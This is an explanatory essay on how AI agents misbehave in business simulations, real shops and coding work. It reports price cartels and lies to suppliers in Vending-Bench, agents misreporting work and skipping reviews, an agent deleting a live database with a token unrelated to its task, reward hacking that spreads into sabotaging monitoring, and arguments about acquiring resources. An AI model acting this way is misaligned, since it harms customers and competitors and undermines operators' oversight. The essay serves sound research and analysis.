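An agent in a pricing game can misbehave only through the prices it sets. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI models in business settings, built a simulation that allows more kinds of misconduct, in which an agent runs a vending machine for months. At first, it was difficult to keep the agent on task. In one run described in *Vending-Bench* (2025), the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet treated its orders as delivered before they had arrived, failed to stock the machine, and after about 18 simulated days sent formal notice that the business was closing. When the daily fee continued, it sent an emergency email about unauthorised charges. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes the current version, which lasts a simulated year and adds dishonest suppliers and late deliveries. In a competitive variant called the Arena, several agents run machines at the same location and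 can email, pay and trade with one another.

Soltes and Jung (2026), of Harvard Business School, worked with Andon Labs to test how 20 commercially available models ran a business when told to maximise profit over a year. According to Harvard's *Single-minded pursuit of profit can get firms in trouble*, each agent started with $500 and a small stock of snacks and drinks, and had to find suppliers, haggle, set prices and deal with complaints. Some traded alone and others in groups of four. Their instructions neither encouraged nor prohibited cutting legal or ethical corners.

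Many of the agents refused refunds by describing defects as normal variation in the product, or by citing company policies that did not exist. Three agents formed a price-fixing group they named the Bay Street Triumvirate, which broke up when one discovered another selling below the agreed price. The way the simulation charged for computing also affected how agents handled refunds. Agents paid $2 a day plus a fee for the text they processed, so deliberation cost them money. According to their logs, the agents went from weighing each refund request to dismissing most of them outright, often without review. An operator who includes an agent's running costs in its profit target gives it a reason to think less about customers, perhaps without realising it.

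Soltes says the agents deliberately chose the misconduct to raise profits. Li, Acquisti and colleagues (2026) give a more mixed picture in *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce*. They classified 2,583 emails that agents built on 13 models sent one another in 20 Arena runs, and labelled 12.6% misaligned, meaning they contained a false statement of fact, manipulation, collusion or a threat. Repeating the analysis with two other judge models gave 11.5% and 10.4%. About 65% of the misaligned emails were false statements and about 21% were collusion.

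Many of the false statements may have been careless. Li and colleagues had the agents' reasoning for 218 of the flagged emails, and it confirmed a bad intention in 33 of them, mostly cases of collusion. The agents also made 137 false claims about payments, such as saying that a sum had been sent. They could have checked every one against their bank records, and in 73% of cases they had looked at those records within the previous simulated day. The researchers saw only summaries of the reasoning, so they will have missed some intentional lies. They also found 69 emails that looked harmless although the reasoning showed the agent knew it was misrepresenting something. Soltes's description seems right for the cartels but unproven for much of the rest. This matters to an operator because a rule against lying won't stop an agent from getting its facts wrong.

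The odds that an agent's next email to a competitor was misaligned were 65% higher if the competitor had recently sent it a misaligned email. Low stock was associated with 58% higher odds, although this association was weaker when other models judged the emails. Neither falling revenue nor a model's ability to make money had a detectable effect.

### Vending-Bench results in 2026

Andon Labs has published results for a series of new models this year, and their conduct has not improved steadily. In February, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 finished its simulated year with about $8,017. Inc. reports that the model had offered a customer a $3.50 refund and then decided not to pay it. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026), published in May, reports that Opus 4.8 still joined price cartels, but less often, and that the company found no deception. Opus 4.8 also earned less. Deception returned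 in June with Claude Fable 5. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* describes the model's plan to make a competitor dependent on it for supplies so that it could dictate his prices. In other business simulations at the company, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs.

The next model, Claude Opus 5, finished with an average balance of $11,182 over five runs in which it traded alone, according to the leaderboard in Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*. But TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) and Vending Times both give this figure as the result of a competition between machines. In the Arena contest in July, Opus 5 came second with about $7,000, according to the Japanese site TechFeed. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol won with about $7,400, and Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, finished with $3,200.

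The agents in that contest made price agreements and then broke them. Vending Times reports that Opus 5 broke 11, GPT-5.6 Sol two and Kimi K3 one. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. TechRepublic reports that Opus 5 paid $8.54 in refunds, and that it recognised a problem under the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, but then coordinated in a similar way.

Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (September 2026) compared three newer models with their predecessors. The reported balances are averages for models trading alone.

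| Model | Final balance | Conduct reported by Andon Labs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers; kept goods it had not paid for; no collusion |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Proposed or joined cartels in all six of its Arena games |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals; refused most refunds; no collusion |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers; refused refunds; rejected collusion about 30 times |

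Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it or its reasoning shows that it made the number up. This test is stricter than the one Li and colleagues applied to emails, and some of the cases are hard to explain as mistakes. Opus 5.5 once multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and gave the results to a new supplier as its previous distributor's prices. In another run, it asked its supplier for a discount and did not get one. It then told a competing supplier that it was currently paying the prices it had asked for, and the competitor matched them.

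The model with the highest balance did not lie, although lying can evidently save money on an individual order. Andon Labs says the earlier GPT-5.5 also scored well without misconduct. Distill Intelligence's *Andon Labs*, a summary of the company's work, adds that GPT-5.5 beat Claude Opus 4.7 in the Arena without deceiving anyone. An operator choosing among these models could have picked an honest one without giving up profit.

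However, a model that behaves well under one target can behave badly under another, as GPT-6 Astra did in *CoffeeBench* (2026). *CoffeeBench* put models in charge of simulated coffee roasters and told them that their boards would judge them on revenue alone, with a target of $20,000. On the first day, GPT-6 Astra proposed that it and a rival roaster sell each other their starting 30 kilograms of coffee at $1,000 a kilogram. Each would record $30,000 of revenue, and neither would be any better off. The rival, Claude Sonnet 5.5, had the same target and declined. When the rival was a second GPT-6 Astra, the two made this kind of trade in every run. They also did so when the target was net income, under accounting rules that let them keep the purchased coffee on their books at the inflated price. Whether such a scheme goes ahead may therefore depend on which model runs the other roaster.

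### The shopkeeper that gave its margin away

Agents running real shops have so far failed in a very different way. In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The part of the instructions reproduced in Anthropic's *Project Vend* includes a directive to generate profits and a warning that the agent, nicknamed Claudius, would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero, but nothing about being generous.

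Claudius lost money, mostly through giveaways, discounts and poor decisions. Customers persuaded it to issue discount codes, and it let others use those codes to reduce prices it had already quoted. It gave away a tungsten cube and sold other metal items for less than they had cost. When someone offered $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that sells for $15 online, Claudius replied that it would keep the request in mind. An employee pointed out that a 25% staff discount made little sense when nearly all the customers were staff. Claudius agreed and announced that it would end the discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

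Anthropic suspects that training the model to be a helpful assistant made it too ready to grant requests. If so, the objective the developer had trained into the model influenced its behaviour more than the operator's written one. The instruction to make a profit was clear enough, though a more forceful version might have helped.

For phase two, Anthropic upgraded its agent, Claudius, to Claude Sonnet 4.0 and then 4.5. Anthropic's second *Project Vend* report (2025) says that Claudius could now always see what it had paid for its stock and could collect payment before placing an order, but it still had to go through a person to buy anything. One of the most effective changes was a procedure that made it research prices and delivery times before quoting them. By the end of the phase, weeks with a negative margin had largely disappeared.

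A second agent, which Anthropic installed as chief executive to impose discipline, probably did not help. Discounts fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. The second agent approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. Anthropic notes that it ran on the same model as Claudius and shared many of its blind spots, which is a reason to doubt any arrangement where one copy of a model supervises another.

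Claudius also remained easy to mislead. Claudius and its chief executive were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of a future delivery of onions, until a staff member told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. Claudius tried to hire a security guard at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. Nobody had told it to obey the law, but these mistakes seem to have come from ignorance and haste rather than a choice to break the law for profit.

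Other businesses run by agents have mostly struggled. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) says that by that month the company had installed seven agent-run vending machines in the offices of AI and related companies, with more than $14,000 in sales. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) says *Wall Street Journal* reporters manipulated one such machine into giving away its entire stock. It also cites a September 2026 account of an Andon Labs agent running a shop that had no customers and was losing money fast. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google devise and run real online businesses. In early December 2026 its page listed 15 of these, with 12 sales between them and all losing money.

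Almost all the evidence that agents will cheat for profit comes from simulations. In real shops, the more common problem has been that agents make no profit. The two sets of results are hard to compare because the shop in Anthropic's office used older models, had no competitor to collude with, and had customers who tried to trick it for fun, which simulated customers rarely do.

### Broad goals make it easier to cheat

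People can also become less honest when they give a machine a goal instead of doing a task themselves. In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) asked participants to report die rolls and paid them more for higher numbers, so they could gain by over-reporting. About 95% of participants were honest when they reported the rolls themselves. Among those who had a machine report for them, about 75% were honest when they had to write explicit rules, such as which number to report for each roll. Only between 12% and 16% were honest when they just set a goal, on a dial running from maximum accuracy to maximum profit.

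A likely explanation is that cheating by writing a rule, such as "report a six when the die shows a two", requires spelling out the lie, while turning a dial towards profit does not. A manager who types "maximise profit" is in much the same position as the participants with the dial. The manager may sincerely not want any laws broken, or may prefer not to know, but the instruction is the same in both cases. Reporting die rolls for small payments is very different from running a company, so the percentages shouldn't be applied to businesses, but the difference between setting goals and writing rules is large enough to take seriously.

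Köbis and colleagues also gave fully dishonest instructions to human agents and language models, and the models were far more likely to carry them out. Task-specific prohibitions reduced the models' compliance but usually did not eliminate it. Employees who refuse dishonest instructions are an informal safeguard, which a company can lose by automating their jobs unless the model also refuses.

### Do the models know that it is only a simulation?

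The main objection to the vending-machine results is that the models may recognise that they are being tested. A model that believes its suppliers and customers are fictional may treat a false quote as a legitimate move in a game, like a bluff in poker, rather than as fraud. On this view, Vending-Bench shows how models play business games but is weak evidence of how they would treat a real supplier.

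This objection has some merit. Nobody lost money when Opus 5.5 invented a price history, and the real shops have produced nothing like the Bay Street Triumvirate. But awareness of a test can distort the results in either direction. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* raises the opposite concern, that an agent might price competitively because it detects a test and then collude once in use, much as Volkswagen's diesel cars cut their emissions only during inspections. Test awareness alone also can't explain why models behave so differently in the same simulation. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Sol each ran the same vending machine for a year. Even if both took it for a game, only GPT-6 Sol lied to suppliers.

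An operator can't simply rely on a model to tell a simulation from a real deployment. A purchasing agent in a real company deals with suppliers through emails that look much like simulated ones, and if it wrongly concludes that it is in a test, it could deceive real people. So the simulations are good evidence of what these models can do when told only to maximise profit, but weak evidence of how often they would do it in live trading, and the 12.6% of misaligned emails is not a reliable forecast for real companies.

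### Who is at fault when the instruction omits the law?

Calvano's pricing algorithms held a table of numbers and had no information about competition law, so everything they did followed from the objective people chose and the market people put them in. If the operator did not want collusive prices, the objective was misspecified.

Language models are harder to judge, because they already know a good deal about what the law requires. A company that tells a new human manager to maximise profit relies on the manager to know that this excludes forming a cartel, and would blame one who didn't. Operators rely on language models in the same way, and with some models this works. Opus 5.5 turned down collusion about thirty times under a profit target much like the one that led Opus 5 to form cartels in every Arena game. Neither target ruled out collusion, so the difference must come from the developer's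 training.

Leaving out "obey the law" is misspecification whenever the most profitable behaviour would be illegal and the operator would not want it. If a model recognises that a plan is illegal and carries it out anyway, as TechRepublic reports that Opus 5 did, the model is also faulty. The operator is responsible for fixing the instructions, and the developer for fixing the model. Soltes suggests that the simplest way to assign responsibility may be to hold the supervising manager accountable in both cases, though he points out that a manager who must check every decision loses much of the benefit of automating them.

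Adding the missing sentence takes almost no effort, and the results for GPT-5.4 suggest that capable models often follow it. It would not have stopped Claudius from signing the onion contract, because Claudius did not know about the law, or from selling tungsten cubes at a loss, which was legal. Researchers could test the sentence directly by running the same models through the Arena with and without it and counting the cartels. Even a good result would not show whether agents keep following such an instruction during long stretches of ordinary work, when it gets in the way of finishing the job.

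## How do AI agents depart from instructions in everyday work?

The best evidence on ordinary work comes from programming, where people gave agents real tasks early and many tools keep a log of the conversation. A programmer might ask an agent to fix a fault on a checkout page without touching the database. The agent reads the code, edits files, runs commands and reports back. Programmers complain most often that the agent broke a rule they had stated. Lasting damage is rare in these logs, but a single case can lock a company's customers out of their own records.

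### How training rewards the appearance of success

Developers train coding agents partly by trial and error. The agent attempts a task many times, automated tests check each attempt, and training makes the steps that led to a pass more likely. Passing the tests is a proxy for writing code that works. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, points out that training therefore reinforces successful cheating as well as honest work.

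Training is more likely to teach a model to fake success when the tasks are hard. Suppose a model solves an easy task honestly in 60 of 100 attempts and fakes a pass in 2. Nearly all the rewarded attempts are honest, so training mostly strengthens honest work. On a task beyond its ability, the same model might solve none and still fake a pass in 2. Every rewarded attempt is then a fake, and training on that task teaches only faking. Developers can't simply drop the hard tasks, because a model has little left to learn from easy ones.

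Ratings have a similar weakness, as in Dragan's example of the assistant that stole a restaurant booking. A rater who can't check the work will probably prefer "everything is working" to "I could not run the tests". Ratings can also teach habits nobody intended. Rogero recounts how OpenAI wanted to give its models a "Nerdy" persona and trained a second model to score answers for that persona. Answers that mentioned goblins and similar creatures scored higher, so the models learned to mention them. OpenAI then used some of those answers to train later models, and several versions of ChatGPT kept mentioning goblins.

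A model might pick up such habits without aiming at the score. Rogero describes a 2026 experiment in which researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research tried to tell the two apart. They trained OpenAI's o3 to hold certain beliefs about what users and developers wanted and what the grading software rewarded, then tested it where human instructions and the grader conflicted. The model strongly favoured the grader, increasingly so as its training progressed. The experiment covered only one model, now an old one, but the result is what we would expect if training on scores teaches a model to seek them.

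Habits that agents learn in training carry over easily to office work, where no software grades them. An agent that learned to satisfy raters may report success before it has checked its work. One that learned to pass tests may look for a way round a check that blocks it, and one never penalised for side effects may change far more than its user asked.

### Broken rules outnumber misread requests

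*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines 20,574 coding sessions from 1,639 software projects, dating from September 2024 to April 2026. The programmers had published their logs or agreed to share them. About 12,200 sessions took place in a code editor, where people tend to work closely with the agent, and the other 8,300 on a command line, where they tend to hand over larger tasks.

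The researchers counted an episode only if the programmer objected or made a correction in the conversation. They used OpenAI's GPT-5.4 to process each session as a whole, and it proposed 29,896 episodes, with quotations from the log as evidence. In a sample of 100, the researchers found that the model sometimes flagged behaviour the programmer had not minded, or attributed failures to the agent without enough evidence in the log. They therefore had GPT-5.4 check every claim against its evidence in a second pass, which left 16,118 episodes. Two experts reviewed 200 of these and judged 93% genuine. Reviewers also read 30 whole sessions and rated the method's coverage at an average of 1.77 out of 2, so it probably missed few of the visible breakdowns.

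GPT-5.4 then sorted the episodes into categories that two researchers had developed by reading samples. An episode could belong to several categories, so the shares in the table add up to more than 100%.

| What the agent did | All sessions | Code editor | Command line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broke an explicit constraint | 38.3% | 32.3% | 49.5% |
| Misread what the programmer wanted | 27.0% | 28.4% | 24.3% |
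| Misreported its own work | 22.6% | 20.4% | 26.7% |
| Wrote faulty code | 17.8% | 22.9% | 8.5% |
| Misdiagnosed the technical problem | 11.6% | 12.8% | 9.3% |
| Went beyond the request | 10.2% | 11.5% | 7.8% |
| Botched a command | 2.9% | 2.1% | 4.3% |

Broken constraints top this list, well ahead of misread intentions in second place, which suggests that vague requests are not the main problem. Some agents kept asking for confirmation after the programmer had told them not to. Another was asked for a minimal change that would let one database column hold empty values, and expanded it into a full migration.

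Tang and colleagues traced 15% of episodes to an ambiguous or incomplete instruction and 36% to an agent's failure to follow an instruction it had clearly received. In 27% the log did not reveal the cause. Even if vague requests caused all of these unexplained cases, vagueness would account for only 42% of the total. Among the episodes in which the agent misread the request, the programmer had left an important gap in only 44%. For example, one asked for "pagination" and got a page that scrolls forever instead of one with page numbers.

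These figures are less precise than they look. GPT-5.4 agreed with the experts about the cause in only 72% of a test sample, and the two experts agreed with each other in 65%. Programmers are also more likely to complain about a broken rule than about a small coding error they can fix themselves. The gap between broken constraints and misread requests is only four percentage points in code editors but 25 points on the command line, and classification errors and selective complaints seem unlikely to explain all of the larger gap. Operators should therefore expect better requests to remove only part of the problem. When an agent breaks a rule the operator stated clearly, the fault probably lies in the developer's training or in the software around the model.

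In 90.5% of episodes, the programmer lost only time, effort or trust, and in 8.4% the agent damaged something that was easy to restore. Agents did damage that was hard to reverse in only 11 episodes, or 0.07%. For example, they published a release without confirmation or deleted work that the programmer had not yet saved to the project's history. Five of the 11 episodes affected systems outside the project. When command-line agents did damage, it reached outside systems in 8% of cases, compared with 2% for agents in editors.

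Tang and colleagues warn against taking the low damage as proof that the agents are safe, because programmers were catching the mistakes as they happened. Of the 1,504 episodes with a visible resolution, the agent fixed 91% after the programmer pushed back and only 3% on its own initiative. The warning is sensible, but the 91% is partly a result of the study's design, which left out mistakes the agent caught before anyone complained.

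Between February 2025 and April 2026, the number of episodes per user message fell by roughly one per ten messages over a year. Likely reasons include better models and the growth of command-line sessions, which had 0.05 episodes per message against 0.13 in editors. Broken constraints and misreported work made up a growing share of episodes, while faulty code, misdiagnosis and overreach made up a shrinking share. When the researchers analysed command-line and editor sessions separately, the share of broken constraints rose in both. The rise in misreporting was not statistically significant in either, so it may come largely from the move to the command line.

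Tang and colleagues suggest that developers reward what they can measure. Tests show whether code runs, but it is harder to score whether an agent followed a rule or reported honestly. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model of employees would predict the same pattern. The logs can't confirm this explanation. Programmers may also have started giving agents longer lists of rules, which would give the agents more rules to break.

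### Overselling and skipped checks

Programmers can object only to what they notice. In an August 2026 study, the AI research group Transluce looked for misconduct whether or not the user had complained. Rogero cites this study as evidence that cheating is not limited to tests. Transluce examined 8,600 sessions from its own staff's use of coding agents and from SWE-chat, a public collection that also supplied about a quarter of the sessions in Tang and colleagues' study. Because the two studies overlap, they are not fully independent evidence.

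Transluce measured two kinds of behaviour. An agent oversells when it leads its user to believe the work is more complete, or better checked, than the agent's own records support. It evades monitoring when it weakens a check on its work without the user's permission. Transluce counted an instance as severe if the agent acted flagrantly, for example by inventing a test result, or if the consequences were serious, such as unreviewed code going live. It did not count an honest misreading of a log as severe.

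The language model Claude Opus 5 judged each session against a written rubric, and had to set out its evidence before giving a verdict. To develop the rubric, the researchers began with a short description of each behaviour and some annotated sessions, which Claude Fable expanded into step-by-step instructions with worked examples. They tried the rubric on 100 randomly chosen sessions, read the cases it marked as severe and rewrote it. GPT-5.6 Sol then made the best case against each severe verdict and decided whether to overturn it, and the researchers revised the rubric again after reading the disagreements. A false claim still counted if the agent later apologised for it or corrected it.

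Severe overselling appeared in 1.8% of SWE-chat sessions and severe evasion in 1.9%. In one case, a faulty tool returned blank replies to all of an agent's questions, and the agent listed decisions that its user had never made. Agents that evaded checks often reasoned that a change was too small to need the full review, even when the user had explicitly asked for it. The unreviewed code goes live whatever the motive, though these agents seem to be trying to finish sooner more than to resist oversight.

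A company running 1,000 similar sessions a week could expect about 18 with severe overselling and 19 with severe evasion, but its own rate might be quite different. A single user accounted for almost half of the severe evasion cases, possibly because that user's projects had unusually explicit review rules. Many other sessions involved no review at all, so there was nothing to evade. The average may therefore understate the problem for a business that imposes strict checks on its agents. It also leaves out some lies of omission, because they are hard to spot without reading an entire transcript.

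Transluce published rates for individual models but warned against comparing them, because each model worked on a different, non-random set of tasks. Programmers may save an expensive model for long jobs with many checks and use a cheap one for quick fixes that nobody reviews. The expensive model could then have the worse record even if it was more careful.

Serious incidents make up a larger share of public complaints than of the episodes Tang and colleagues studied. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 incidents that users reported on sites such as GitHub and Hacker News. A language model classified the reports, and nobody has verified the events. It labelled 43% as overeagerness, 17% as destructive actions and 6% as reward hacking. It also rated 3.4% as severe, meaning irreversible or critical harm, whereas Tang and colleagues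 found hard-to-reverse damage in 0.07% of episodes. The definitions differ, but much of the gap probably arises because people are more likely to post publicly about serious damage than about minor problems, such as an agent asking an unnecessary question.

### The PocketOS deletion

One of those disasters happened at PocketOS, a small company whose software car-rental firms use to manage bookings and payments. The AI Incident Database dates it to 24 April 2026. The founder, Jer Crane, described it the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, while he was still trying to recover the data. The agent, the coding tool Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job in the company's staging environment, a separate area for testing changes.

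The agent ran into a mismatch between login credentials and decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. It searched for an access token, found one in a file unrelated to its task, and used it to send the command. The volume held the live database, and the deletion took nine seconds, too fast for anyone to intervene.

The agent decided to delete the volume, though nobody had asked it to delete anything. It used a credential unrelated to its task and did not check what the volume contained. It was also under a standing rule not to run destructive commands unless the user requested them. The wording Crane reproduces covers commands for managing versions of code, not databases, but a careful employee would have seen that the reason for the rule applied even more strongly here.

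When Crane asked why it had done this, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment, and listed the principles it had violated. Crane calls this a confession, but it is weak evidence of what led to the deletion, because a language model can write a plausible explanation whether or not it is accurate. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that models did not consistently admit to attempted cheating when asked, and said it was wrong less than half the time.

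Other people's decisions made the agent's mistake more damaging. PocketOS had created the token to manage web addresses, but according to Crane, every Railway token had full authority over the account, and Railway gave no warning of this. Railway's system deleted the volume without asking for confirmation. It also stored the volume's backups in the same volume, so they were lost too, and the most recent backup PocketOS could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from firms that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping those firms rebuild the bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

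The agent's command would have returned an error if its token had been limited to web addresses, and a recent backup stored elsewhere would have reduced the damage to a short interruption for PocketOS. Neither precaution would have changed what the agent tried to do, and a better-behaved agent would have left the weak permissions in place for a later accident to expose. Crane mostly blames Cursor and Railway, with good reason, but PocketOS had also left a powerful token where the agent could read it. Railway's documentation, which Crane quotes, stated that wiping a volume deletes its backups.

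Mallett (2026), in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database*, reports a 30-hour outage and the recovery of the data two days later. The AI Incident Database credits Railway with helping to restore the data and improving its safeguards.

### How often do current models cheat?

The coding logs end in April 2026, and developers have since replaced most of the models in them. More recent figures are available from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. One of its tests measures how often agents cheat while completing ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with each variant run five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. For example, one agent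 that had to free up space in a shared file store deleted a large file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting this.

| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

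All the models attempted the same scenarios, so this comparison is fairer than one based on real logs, but it is still imprecise. Faisal gives a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Opus 5.5, so a difference of a few percentage points is a weak reason to choose one model over another. The gap between Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 is far too large to be due to chance. Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself but also sells private evaluations to developers, which is a possible conflict of interest.

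A low rate here doesn't guarantee good conduct elsewhere, since Opus 5.5 lied to suppliers in Andon Labs' vending-machine simulation. An operator would learn more by testing its own agent in a few scenarios built around the tools and permissions the agent will have.

### Do more capable models cheat more?

Studies disagree on whether more capable models cheat more. AISI studied cheating in its cybersecurity tests, where a model must hack into a simulated system to find a hidden string of characters while staying within set limits. Every model it analysed tried to break those limits some of the time, with no clear link between how often a model did so and how capable it was. Rogero collects several other results. Cursor found that more capable models generally cheat more, except among OpenAI's GPT models. On the ImpossibleBench benchmark, more capable models also generally cheated more, except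 among Claude models, but on another benchmark, SpecBench, they cheated less. The evaluation group METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model it had tested with the same set-up.

Cheating can also make a model look more capable than it is, which makes rankings based on benchmark scores less reliable. Cursor used a model to review 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at a benchmark of software problems. The reviewing model classified 63% of the successful attempts as having retrieved a known solution instead of working one out.

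How often a model cheats seems to depend more on its training than on its capability. In the Reward Hacking Benchmark, Thaman (2026) tested 13 models on multi-step tasks that offered shortcuts, and found cheating rates from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. DeepSeek-R1-Zero also cheated more than DeepSeek-V3, a sibling model that had not had the same reinforcement learning. In Gray Swan's results, Anthropic's rate fell from 14.1% with Opus 5 to 4.1% with Opus 5.5, so a developer can apparently reduce cheating while improving a model.

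Task difficulty may explain some of the remaining disagreement. According to Rogero, Thaman found that models which behave well on standard tasks may start cheating on harder versions. An agent that can do a job honestly has little reason to cheat, so its cheating rate depends on how often it gets stuck and how often it cheats when stuck. Suppose an older model gets stuck on 40% of a company's tasks and cheats on a fifth of those, or 8% of all tasks. A newer model gets stuck on only 10% but cheats on half of those, or 5% of all tasks. The newer model looks safer, but if the company gives it harder work on which it gets stuck 40% of the time, it will cheat on 20% of tasks.

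This account is a conjecture, but one of AISI's cases fits it well. AISI accidentally set a task that nobody could solve. The model kept looking for another way in, and eventually ran code on an outside internet service to try to reach AISI's own testing systems. It did no damage, though AISI believes it could have succeeded against less secure systems. Companies also set impossible tasks by accident, for example by asking an agent to update a file that someone has deleted. In such cases, an agent that stops and reports the obstacle is much safer than one that keeps trying.

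More capable agents can do more harm when they cheat, even if they cheat no more often. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face while trying to beat a test. More capable agents may also hide their cheating better. Thaman found that in 72% of cheating episodes, the model explicitly justified the exploit in its written reasoning, often presenting it as legitimate problem-solving. In AISI's tests, however, models often cheated without mentioning it in their reasoning.

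### From cheating on tests to wider misconduct

Rogero summarises an experiment by Anthropic researchers, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, 2025). As their model learned to reward hack, or cheat on its training tasks, it also became far more likely to deceive people, disrupt monitoring and sabotage safety research. Further training on human feedback removed this behaviour from casual chats but not from more complex tasks. An operator who tries out a model by chatting with it could therefore miss the problem until after giving the model tools and a long assignment.

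MacDiarmid and colleagues reduced the wider misconduct by telling the model during training that reward hacking was acceptable, a method called inoculation prompting. It probably works because a model that cheats with permission is still following instructions, so it doesn't learn to disregard people's wishes. Rogero notes that researchers don't understand well why the method works, that later work has found gaps in it, and that MacDiarmid and colleagues recommend it only as one defence among several.

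It is unclear how far this applies to the models that businesses buy. Faisal mentions an August 2026 study in which Anthropic again found that models that had learned to cheat in training went on to more serious misconduct, but both studies come from a single developer. Models that misbehave in one way also don't always misbehave in others. Opus 5.5 lied to suppliers but refused to join cartels in the same simulation. An operator who catches an agent cheating on a test has good reason to examine the rest of its work, but can't assume that it also engages in sabotage.

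Agents can also learn to cheat from one another without any further training. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents built on six models. The agents could see a shared record of their teammates' work. Of those that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated too, although agents rarely cheated when working alone. Most agents copied the cheat even when the record marked it as rejected. When agents that had seen an accepted cheat were later given a new problem and an empty record, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of agents whose earlier record had also been empty. A company that runs several agents on one project should probably remove rejected cheats from the shared record, because labelling them as rejected does little to stop other agents from copying them.

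## Would business software try to acquire money, access or leverage?

Most of the agents in the coding logs broke rules to finish one job and kept nothing afterwards. Software could do much more harm if it gathered money, access or leverage over people to help with whatever it had to do next. Gathering them would be an instrumental goal, meaning one that a system pursues because it helps to reach another goal.

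In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that even a chess-playing robot would try to break into other machines and acquire resources unless its designers took special care. It would do this without being programmed to, because more computing power would help it win more games. Omohundro described such drives as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted" (quoted in Clark, *The Veto Variable*, 2026). In 2012 the philosopher Nick Bostrom similarly argued that intelligent systems with a wide range of goals would probably try to protect themselves, keep their goals unchanged, improve their abilities and technology, and acquire resources. Philosophers call this the instrumental convergence thesis, because very different goals converge on the same means.

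### Five premises

Omohundro and Bostrom had in mind systems far more capable than anything a business ran at the time. Their argument applies to business software only if five premises hold, and any of them may be false for a given system.

| Premise | Pricing engine | Purchasing agent |
|---|---|---|
| The system pursues outcomes over time | Only if its objective counts future profit | Yes, if its job is to keep the office supplied |
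| More resources make those outcomes easier to reach | Slightly: more data might improve its forecasts | Yes: a bigger budget allows bulk discounts |
| Acquiring resources is among its available actions | Hardly: it can only set prices | Yes: it has email, a budget and credentials |
| The cost does not outweigh the gain | Rarely arises | Depends on the length of the job and on what the objective leaves out |
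| The trained system really chooses in this way | Yes, within its list of prices | Only observation can tell |

Lack of means is the main thing that stops a pricing engine from acquiring money, access or leverage. Calvano's algorithms did count future profit, and their high prices brought in extra money, but the money went to the firms and the algorithms had no way to spend it. A more capable algorithm limited to the same list of prices would be no more able to do so. Market power is the only resource an engine can gain just by setting prices. An engine that gave enough weight to future profit could in principle learn to sell below cost until a rival closed, and then charge more. An operator can rule this out by setting a minimum price.

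The purchasing agent that keeps an office stocked with printer toner has many more options. A larger budget would let it buy in bulk, and the right to approve its own orders would let it buy without waiting for a manager. It could ask the finance department for more money, apply to a supplier for credit, or use a manager's password that somebody left in a shared file. A good employee would ask the finance department, so trying to acquire resources isn't in itself a sign that anything has gone wrong.

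Whether an agent benefits from acquiring money, access or leverage depends partly on how long its job lasts. Suppose it needs 30 steps to obtain approval rights, which then save it 2 steps on every order. Obtaining them would add 28 steps to a job with one order but save 170 steps on a job with 100.

How an agent weighs the downsides of acquiring money, access or leverage also depends on what its objective leaves out. Like the machine in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, an agent whose objective covers only price and delivery time has no reason, within that objective, to avoid breaching company policy. It could therefore favour using a stolen password if doing so lowered the price or sped up delivery.

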